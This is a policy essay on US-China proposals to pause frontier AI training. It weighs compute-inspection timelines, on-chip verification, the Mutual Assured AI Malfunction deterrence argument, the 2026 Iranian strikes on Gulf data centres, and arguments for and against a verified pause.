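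### Before inspections work

Inspections cannot remove the fear of a secret lead until they are running. Plan A handles the period before then in nearly the opposite way from Scher and colleagues.

Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical, staged path to their agreement. The United States and China would begin with declarations, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on important AI systems and data centres, and notify each other of large training runs in advance. Negotiations on banning such runs would come only in the third stage, and the ban would take effect in the fourth. Until then, either country could rush to finish a larger model. Advance notice would make the rush less surprising, but the rival would also learn when sabotage would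 do the most damage.

Once the agreement takes effect, inspectors start with the largest clusters. Readers can compare the draft's timetable with how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap.

| Cluster size in H100s | Registered by | Time needed to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
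| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

A cluster of 5,000 chips could reach the cap in just over two days, before inspectors had to register it on day 10. But in ten days it could perform only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek's R1, so its owner would gain very little.

A cluster that inspectors never found would be more serious. Hidden chips numbering 10,000 could do 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in about four months, while 1,000 would need more than three years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips but are unsure about one with 1,000. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and they expect each government to assume that the other is hiding some chips. American officials would want to account for the smuggled chips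 before they believed a Chinese declaration.

Plan A would freeze development much earlier. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries would publicly declare their compute and pause all new training runs while they negotiated, which could take a long time. They would probably use inference-only verification to check the pause. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so inspectors could connect the chips with slow cables that allow inference but not large-scale training. This is simpler than measuring the size of each training run, so a complete freeze is easier to check than a partial one.

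An inference-only freeze would still let models do research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that monitoring would become harder as AI improved. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which is about when talks under Plan A would begin. If he is right, each side could have its models design better training methods during the negotiations. It could not train a new model with them while the freeze held, but it would have a head start if it broke the freeze.

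More complete verification would take longer. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for monitoring data centres under Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. Until then, each government would have to rely on declarations, its own spies and whatever basic checks were ready.

The scenario is a weak test of whether the parties would hold back during those years. It assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have a reason to. The scenario can therefore explore Chinese cheating, but it provides little evidence about whether an American president would order a rush, a breakout or an attack if talks went badly.

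Kokotajlo expects constant contact to help. He compares Plan A to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side talking all the time. That would let a government ask quickly about a suspicious power reading before acting. He also notes that the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project throughout the alliance, so contact did not require much trust.

Governments could also shorten the dangerous period by preparing before talks begin. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, argues that near-term research and policy can reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements. Kokotajlo wants companies to start developing inference-only kits for existing data centres. Such work needs no treaty, and neither country gives up any AI capability by doing it.

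### When inspections create targets

Inspections can also make an attack easier. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens a state's security. They find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. A state that intends to comply may still refuse inspections because it fears what an enemy would do with the results.

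MIRI's draft shows how this could happen with AI. Each country would have to provide a register of its large chip clusters, with their locations, types, quantities and network connections, and update it every 90 days. The register would help inspectors, but also anyone planning to sabotage or bomb the sites. Scher and colleagues accept this, and even see an advantage in concentrated chips being easier to disable if a country breaks out of the agreement.

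They also point out that the largest data centres and their power lines are already visible to satellites, so declaring such a site reveals little about its location. Disclosure is riskier for smaller and military sites, so the draft allows inspectors to rely more on automated checks and less on physical access at sensitive facilities. Other countries might see that flexibility as a loophole.

Plan A would make some data centres vulnerable on purpose, because computing power could keep growing during the deal and make a race after its collapse faster than the one it stopped. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the Kokotajlo interview, each side could hold kill switches for the other's new chips. The countries could also build new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them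 without starting a world war.

This makes breakout less rewarding, because the cheater would lose its newest chips. But Friedman argues that deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite pre-emption, and that a government might seize or destroy them in a false alarm. If each side can disable only the other's chips, whoever acts first keeps its own and gains the first-strike advantage that the deal was supposed to remove. A switch that shut down both sides' new chips together would give neither side a reason to act first, although a country with more old chips would still have an advantage.

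### Guarantees built into chips

One reply to Coe and Vaynman is to build verification into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in *Part III* of a report series on the idea. Each AI chip would work with a small security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could confirm that the chip had not been used in a banned training run while revealing almost nothing else about the chip's use. A military data centre could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only a short statement of compliance.

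The processor could also block banned work in the future. During a standstill, an owner could lock its chips out of large training runs for a fixed period and show its rival that it had done so. A government might then rely on the lock instead of a promise. But a government that wanted to cheat could train on chips without the device, so the lock's value depends on how well undeclared chips can be found.

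Both countries would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie recall long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, and expect similar worries about hidden flaws in a security processor. They suggest a joint design, or two processors, one from each side, that must both authorize the chip before it will run. Inspectors could also take finished devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

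Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could use these devices to guarantee that their AI work will not threaten others' security, which would remove the incentive to attack them pre-emptively. The hardest guarantee to verify would be that a country is not developing technology that could defeat another's nuclear deterrent. A cap on training is easier to check, but it does not stop a government from using existing AI to work on missile defence. To rule that out in the long term, inspectors might have to monitor the country's entire research system, which would create the exposure the devices were meant to avoid.

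The guarantees also do little to hide where chips are, because a system covering all AI chips would need a register of chip factories and data centres. They would protect the secrecy of a site's work much better. The devices would probably also arrive too late for the first negotiations. Scher and colleagues think secure on-chip controls are two to five years away, and that fitting them to existing chips or building new ones would take longer still, although weaker versions might be ready in months. Governments that opened talks before the controls were ready would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres or switch the chips off.

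## The case that a threat of sabotage keeps rivals at the table

Guarantees built into chips may take years to arrive. A government that pauses before then will want some other assurance that its rival won't race ahead. Advocates of deterrence think it already has one, because it could sabotage the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) develops this idea as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have led to the destruction of both.

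### Why rivals would turn to sabotage

The argument starts with a government that sees a rival trying to build superintelligence alone. The rival could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps gain a decisive strategic advantage. The government can accept neither outcome, so it will try to disable the project before either happens. The rival can foresee this, so it has little reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position and need only recognise it.

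Proponents of this argument mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place. The examples show that fear of a rising rival can lead people to consider a preventive attack, but not that leaders usually carry one out.

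Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a government's possible responses as an escalation ladder that runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

They also propose ways to stop a limited attack from growing into a war. Rivals should tell each other which AI projects they would treat as a threat and how they might respond. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three repeat that the United States must make its position clear. They say states should build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, and allow enough inspection for a rival to distinguish a data centre used to pursue superintelligence from one that serves ordinary customers.

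Hendrycks and colleagues also advise against fortifying data centres. They compare this restraint to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. A state that buried its computers deep underground might appear to be preparing a bid for dominance.

### From threat to agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium as a strategy on its own. Its supporters would halt development when models showed dangerous abilities such as hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. They add that states will break treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force.

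This objection is strong against an exchange of promises but weaker against a verified pause with penalties. MIRI's draft treaty lets parties attack a suspected violator, so it already contains a threat much like MAIM's. The main difference is that MIRI's researchers want states to agree on limits and then enforce them, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat to come first and lead to agreement.

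Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that fear of sabotage could persuade governments to accept inspections they would otherwise be slow to accept. A state that can show its data centre is harmless is less likely to have it sabotaged. Once inspections are running, states can agree on more detailed limits and use the threat of sabotage to enforce them. Hendrycks and Khoja call these tools "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements". On their account, MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

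The argument works best for a state that has nothing to hide. A state that still hopes to win the race might respond to the threat by concealing its work, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

### What the threat does during talks

In the earlier test for waiting, the party valued acting now at 0.5, acting after failed talks at 0.3 and a deal at 0.7, so it needed a 50 percent chance of a deal to justify waiting. Suppose that acting means racing ahead, and that a party that races has a 40 percent chance of losing its project to sabotage, an outcome worth 0.1. Racing now is then worth 0.34 and racing after failed talks 0.22, so the threat of sabotage gives the party good reason to keep talking if the chance of a deal is at least 25 percent.

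But the party may also fear sabotage while it waits.

| Chance of sabotage if the party races | Chance of sabotage while it waits | Chance of a deal needed for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50 percent |
| 40 percent | None | 25 percent |
| 40 percent | 20 percent | 38 percent |
| 40 percent | 40 percent | 58 percent |

In the last case, the threat makes the party less willing to wait. A threat of sabotage therefore helps negotiations only if a party that holds back is much safer than one that races. The government making the threat has to promise to leave a compliant rival alone, and the rival has to believe that promise.

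Covert sabotage makes that promise hard to check. Large training runs can go wrong by accident, so negotiators might blame each other for an ordinary fault or fail to notice a real attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because the prospect of losing a project deters a state no matter who is responsible. That is reasonable in an open race, but during talks a government whose project failed would need to know whether its negotiating partner had broken the promise.

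If a rival could use the talks to move or fortify its computers, the government threatening sabotage would have a reason to attack early, because sabotage might no longer work by the time the talks failed. A standstill could reduce this temptation by covering construction as well as training, so that each side stayed about as vulnerable as it was when the talks began.

### Whether a lead would be worth attacking over

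MAIM assumes that governments will see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons why governments might not. The American lead might stay small, nuclear deterrence might hold, and China could steal the American model. Other sceptics also make the first two arguments.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive self-improvement, which they call an intelligence recursion when it is fully automated, could make even a lead of a few months enormous. An unsigned comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently by a MAIM co-author, adds that stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. If so, theft could be a relatively mild way for a trailing state to protect itself, though it would do little for a state without the chips to run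 the stolen model at scale.

Governments may also see no emergency even if one exists. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts view the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. If their government shares this view, China has little reason to attack during talks, but American developers who race also have little reason to fear Chinese sabotage. The threat of sabotage becomes more believable as the danger of war rises.

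### Recognising when a rival has crossed the line

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a developer can approach superintelligence in small steps. If no single step justifies an attack, a rival may never find the right moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at intelligence recursion, when huge numbers of AIs build the next generation without human help.

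Even that line may be hard to see. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the early stages of AI improving AI may already be under way, given how much engineering AI coding agents now do. AI's share of the work can rise a little every month, and a foreign intelligence service would have to judge when people had stopped making the important decisions.

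In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes a government could make. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a better algorithm that needs few chips. Senior American policymakers said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed with much less infrastructure than American frontier models required. Arnold fears that such uncertainty could lead each government to strike first because it expects the other to.

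David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, has argued that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

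Vague threats can deter a government from an act it knows is provocative, such as blacking out another country. But an AI company may cross a vague line while trying to build a better product. Negotiators could help by agreeing on a definite line. If a standstill banned training runs above a stated size, each government would know what its rival was likely to punish, and a developer below the limit would have less reason to fear attack.

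### Whether sabotage could stop a programme

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is very exposed to sabotage. Developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge, hot buildings, most companies have weak security, and the most advanced chips come from a fragile supply chain. Developers could build underground to protect their hardware, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

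Wildeford and Delaney reply that a cyberattack might cause only a delay. The developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) are also sceptical in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. Summarising their criticisms, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit them all, because the largest training runs depend on far fewer sites. But it would have to know which sites mattered and keep the developer from shifting work to others.

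Rehman and colleagues also object that, even if sabotage works, a state that gives up its project under threat loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed by a rival, so it may as well keep going and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

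That response shows how a threat could still be useful after failing to deter, but not why a state would stop. Negotiations can give it a reason, because a state that stops under a deal gets its rival's restraint in return, while one that waits for sabotage gets nothing. The threat is therefore more likely to work when an acceptable offer is available.

### The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran showed in March 2026 that data centres can become military targets. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Early reports did not establish whether Iran had aimed at the sites, but its Revolutionary Guard later said it had chosen the Bahrain site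 because AWS hosted US military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in its UAE region at once, and several banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruption. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in mid-September that the damaged sites were still offline, and *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost data in both the UAE and Bahrain.

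The strikes are good evidence that an attacker can disable a large data centre for months, and that backup systems designed for accidents may not withstand several hits at once. They are much weaker evidence that an attacker can halt an AI programme. The facilities were cloud data centres with many kinds of customers, and *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that AWS urged them to move their work to other regions. A developer with spare chips and copies of its models elsewhere could do the same.

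China would find it much harder to strike data centres in the United States than Iran did in the Gulf, because they are thousands of miles away on the territory of a nuclear power. Iran was also already at war, and it said its target in Bahrain hosted American military work. Its attack is therefore weak evidence about whether a government would bomb a data centre in peacetime to slow a rival's AI, or whether threatening to do so would get the rival to negotiate.

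Building data centres far from cities would reduce the number of people killed in an attack, but customers in the cities would still lose the services those data centres provide, as the disruption to banks shows. A government might see such losses as an attack on its economy and respond to them as such.

### Keeping the response short of war

MAIM works only if a state can sabotage its rival without starting a war that it fears more than the rival's AI. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that even a cyberattack on an American AI project is too dangerous. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by threatening massive retaliation and by hiding or fortifying its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than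 MAIM without agreed red lines.

In the RAND commentary, Rehman and colleagues warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the Cold War logic of MAD, in which neither superpower gained by attacking first because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds, because a rival that already had superintelligence might be able to block the attack. A president under MAD could wait for better information about an alarming report, but one under MAIM might not be able to. Mazarr would rather make AI programmes harder to attack, as would Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

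Hendrycks and Khoja say critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, because MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. They also say that many of the dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Both points are fair, but in making the first they concede much of what worries Mazarr. A system that relies on pre-emption gives governments a reason to act early, while talks on a pause require them to wait.

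The ideal MAIM attack would stop a project and do little other harm, but in Fearon's model of first-strike advantage, an attack that gains a lot with little loss leaves the least room for a deal. The danger is smaller if the victim can respond in kind. Disabling a data centre does not disable the other government's hackers, so an attacker might soon lose its own project too. Striking first would still be tempting if one side's computers were much better protected, or if the victim needed the AI it had just lost to hit back.

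Governments might also disagree about who had attacked whom. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja regard them as self-defence against a bid for total power. Most governments now treat training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the stakes become clearer, and point out that MAD would have seemed absurd in 1930. If sabotage came before that change, the victim would probably see it as aggression and might walk out of the talks.

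Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think either country might take such a risk if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. This suggests that the threat of sabotage will be weakest early on, when a pause would be easiest to arrange, and strongest when governments have the least time to negotiate one.

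In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how quickly confidence falls when a strategy needs several things to go right. They also imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

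The milder forms of sabotage may not remain available. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) prefers deterrence to a race, but warns that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, states could threaten only missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A government that expected this would have a reason to seek an agreement while its milder threats still worked, but also a reason to carry them out while it could.

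## The case that pausing helps the rival

Supporters of a verified pause and advocates of deterrence both want to stop anyone from racing to superintelligence. Others think the greater danger is losing that race. They believe the United States and its allies are safest while they are ahead, and that a pause would give up that lead in exchange for a promise China might not keep.

In October 2025 James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a moratorium would slow innovation, strengthen bureaucracies and "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, quotes his warning as a precise statement of the dominant view, then argues against it. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI action plan "Winning the AI Race". According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the plan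 assumes that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages.

### What a lead is meant to buy

Anthropic describes two possible futures in its paper on competition with China. In the first, the United States stays ahead and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, the United States leaves loopholes in its chip controls, Chinese companies catch up with or overtake American ones, and authoritarian governments shape the rules and use the best models to automate repression. Anthropic supports talking to China about safety, and thinks the talks are most likely to succeed if America keeps its lead.

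A lead can also give a developer time to be cautious. A developer nine months ahead could spend three of them on safety tests and still be first, while one that is level with its rival falls behind with every week of testing. This only helps if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead, and people in Washington could not tell Zilan Qian how large a lead would make it willing.

The United States and China agreed to a regular AI dialogue in 2026, while the United States was ahead. That only weakly supports Anthropic's claim, because nobody knows how China would have behaved if the two countries had been evenly matched.

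Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, is very hawkish on Chinese AI but doubts that relative position is the right measure. He argues that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States even if an American system is better. If he is right, neither staying ahead nor capping both countries would remove the danger, though a cap might stop it from growing.

### Who would keep the promise

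Opponents of a pause expect an open society to comply and a closed one to cheat. Remler points out that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work, and that no Chinese company can legally or politically refuse the Communist Party. A secret state project could therefore draw on private companies' engineers and chips. An American company that broke a pause would have to hide the breach from its own staff, investors and the press.

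*China's Cognitive AI Research*, an older study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called agreements based on trust "sterile" unless each side can read the other's scientific literature. It added that the United States and its allies could not follow Chinese work in enough detail. Remler found a similar weakness in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release. If officials are this slow to examine models that anyone can download, they would probably struggle to find one that China had kept secret.

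Inspections would answer much of this objection, but only once they were working.

Beijing's control over its companies could also help a pause. Developers must register public AI products with the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass a security assessment, and the authorities can demand training data and model parameters. The Chinese government could probably enforce a pause at home more easily than the American government, whose companies might challenge it in court, but it is unclear whether it would want to.

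### What a pause cannot give back

A president can end a pause by order, but that would not restore a lead lost during the pause. If China caught up while American developers were stopped, those developers could return to their old pace but would still have lost the months in which they alone would have had the best systems.

Spying could produce this result even if China kept to the agreement's limits on training. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the American lead is slight and that Chinese developers have used theft and sabotage, with help from the state security services, to avoid falling irrecoverably behind. On this account, a pause would make it easier for China to catch up by spying, because American developers would not be moving further ahead in the meantime.

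In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, also accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of extracting American models on an industrial scale. But he said these groups could not reproduce the models' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Copying can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it, so to get ahead during a pause, China would have to do work of its own that the pause forbids.

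The economic objection is less persuasive. Semafor's reporter on Plan A thought its politics read "a bit like a fairy tale", but also thought existing AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. Of Pethokoukis's three complaints, the hardest to answer is that a pause would give China an advantage.

### Stokes's scenario for strikes on data centres

Most people who oppose a pause do not propose attacking anyone. Amodei rejects an outright pause but asks the industry to move more slowly, and Frelinger and Mueller would let American development continue while making it more resilient to attack. Some supporters of a pause accept the use of force, as MIRI's draft treaty shows.

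Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, went further than most in considering how the United States might use force to stop China. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, rather than forecasting whether or when it will arrive. He examines the choices the United States and China would face when both are pursuing AGI, when one is close, when one has it and when both do.

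One of his nine recommendations is for officials to run an exercise on when and how the United States might step in to keep China from building AGI. According to press accounts, he has in mind a surprise breakthrough that puts China close to AGI or gets it there first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as suggesting that sabotage by cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missiles and bombs "the final option" and the one with the greatest risk of escalation. The options include preventive strikes before China has AGI. Agencies would have to work out which sites to hit and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

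Stokes also recommends using diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI. His executive summary urges policymakers to avoid both "unmanaged competition" and "unrealistic cooperation", but it does not require talks to fail before force is used. He also wants the government to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first, which would narrow the gap without destroying anything.

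Some of Mazarr's own analysis weakens the case for a strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power and might fail. He also warns that its arrival may be neither sudden nor observable. A president would need to know that China was close to AGI and that stopping it was worth risking nuclear war. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's progress reliable enough to justify starting a war.

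Several accounts overstated the report. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, described an option the report raised for study as the think tank's proposal. The think tank, CNAS, takes no institutional positions. TechRadar wrote that Stokes's report suggests AGI is inevitable, but he explicitly declines to judge whether it will emerge.

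The reaction in China shows how such planning could affect talks. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the idea "a dangerous delusion" and compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It noted that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official, had co-founded CNAS, and warned that such ideas might become government policy. It also used the report to argue for more international cooperation on AI.

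An exercise held during negotiations could do more damage than a published report. If Chinese officials learned that American agencies were choosing targets, they would have trouble telling whether this was a precaution or preparation for an attack. They might start to move or hide their computers, which would make them look as though they were planning a breakout.

### What a rival does if no pause is coming

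Refusing to pause also has risks. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in Time that China and Russia "would not stand idly by if a U.S. monopoly on power was imminent". Under the earlier test for waiting, a government that sees no chance of a deal should wait only if it loses nothing by acting later, and a government that is falling behind loses something every month.

Stokes's scenario makes this reply more credible. If an American analyst thinks his government should study strikes in case China gets close to AGI, Chinese planners have the same reason to study strikes on the United States, which is ahead. Supporters of an American lead can respond that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition, as Mazarr has reported. But that is less reassuring if the lead becomes as decisive as its supporters hope.

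Measures meant to preserve a lead in AI can also provoke a rival. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which former officials, academics and AI researchers played the competing powers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most of the world's most advanced chips are made. Because the ruling was one person's judgement, it illustrates the fear but is not evidence for it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China for years, and China has not invaded Taiwan.

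### When a pause serves the state that pauses

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues behind *The Selfish Moratorium*, argues that a state could pause out of self-interest, whereas opponents often assume that pausing must be a sacrifice. Unlike a missile, which mainly harms the enemy, a superintelligence that escaped control would also endanger its maker. The paper's model therefore allows the harm from losing control to exceed the benefit of winning. If that harm is severe and likely enough, a moratorium is better for a state than racing, even if the state cares only about itself.

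An example with invented numbers, separate from their model, shows what this argument does and does not establish. A safe victory in the race is worth 1 to a state, a safe victory by its rival −1, and a joint pause 0. The chance of losing control is 20 percent if one state races and 30 percent if both do, because they hurry. If both race and nobody loses control, each is equally likely to win.

| Harm from losing control | Race while rival pauses | Both race | Pause while rival races | Best choice |
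|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 6 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −2.0 | Pause only if the rival does |
| 10 | −1.2 | −3.0 | −2.8 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

The opponents' argument holds in the first row, where each state would cheat on a pause. In the second row, neither wants to cheat, but each will race if it suspects that the other is racing, so inspections could prevent a race. A state would pause alone only in the last row, where the harm has to be so large because pausing still leaves the state exposed to its rival's mistakes.

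The prospects for a pause depend on whether governments expect to gain more than they lose by racing. An essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven argues that governments are moving towards the conditions for a pause, citing polls, open letters and the creation of AI safety institutes. In one 2023 poll, for example, 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity. But public worry is weak evidence of what a president or a general secretary would do, and the essay accepts that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect a net gain from racing.

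Fear of losing the race can also make a pause attractive, even to the state that is ahead. The leading state might see a verified freeze as protection against the kind of Chinese surprise that Stokes imagines. It would do better to freeze while it was still ahead than after China had caught up, although China would be less likely to agree while it was behind.

### Whether China is racing

Much of this dispute depends on China's aims. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that local governments began to adopt AGI initiatives in 2020 and that an August 2025 national plan set targets linked to AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes the March 2026 Five-Year Plan, which tells the country to "explore pathways" towards AGI. The passage also calls for industry-specific models and practical uses.

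Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, said in December 2025 that China's government did not seem especially focused on AGI, but that dangerous outcomes were very possible if that changed. Stokes thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not yet guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley. The planning documents show official interest in AGI, but they are weaker evidence of a crash programme. Large purchases of chips and power for training would be better evidence of one.

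If China is not racing, an American pause is less risky than its opponents fear, and it is harder to argue that the United States has no choice but to race. If China is racing, the risk of a secret breakout is greater, and inspections that could find one are more valuable.

Better intelligence could help settle that question, and safety research could narrow the disagreement over how likely developers are to lose control of their systems. Neither can determine how bad a world led by the Chinese Communist Party would be. In the example above, someone who thought a safe Chinese victory was just as bad as losing control would race whenever China did, however great that harm. With a harm of 6 or 10, though, they would pause if China did.

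## The case for reassurance and incident channels

Advocates of deterrence want a rival to fear an attack on its AI programme. Other researchers, several of them at RAND, worry that this fear could lead to war. They think a preventive attack is possible but unlikely, and that governments can make it even less likely by reassuring each other, protecting their own AI programmes and explaining accidents quickly. Governments could take most of these steps with or without a pause.

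### When a preventive attack is most likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask how continued progress towards AGI would affect international stability. They do not forecast whether progress will continue. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in full in *Import AI 430*.

The risk of a pre-emptive attack depends partly on how much a government expects power to shift. According to the passages in Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. The risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a government whose AI research is well behind could still have years to adapt.

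Another question is whether an attack would work. A cyberattack that delays a rival by three months does little to help a country that is a year behind and not catching up.

Whether a government attacks also depends on what it could lose by attacking, including through retaliation. Covert sabotage and a missile strike differ so much in this respect that a government might rule out one and still consider the other.

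The remaining variable is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes war and any excessive demands the rival might make once it was stronger. American AI is far ahead of Canada's, but Canada has no plans to sabotage American data centres because it does not expect the United States to use AI to destroy it.

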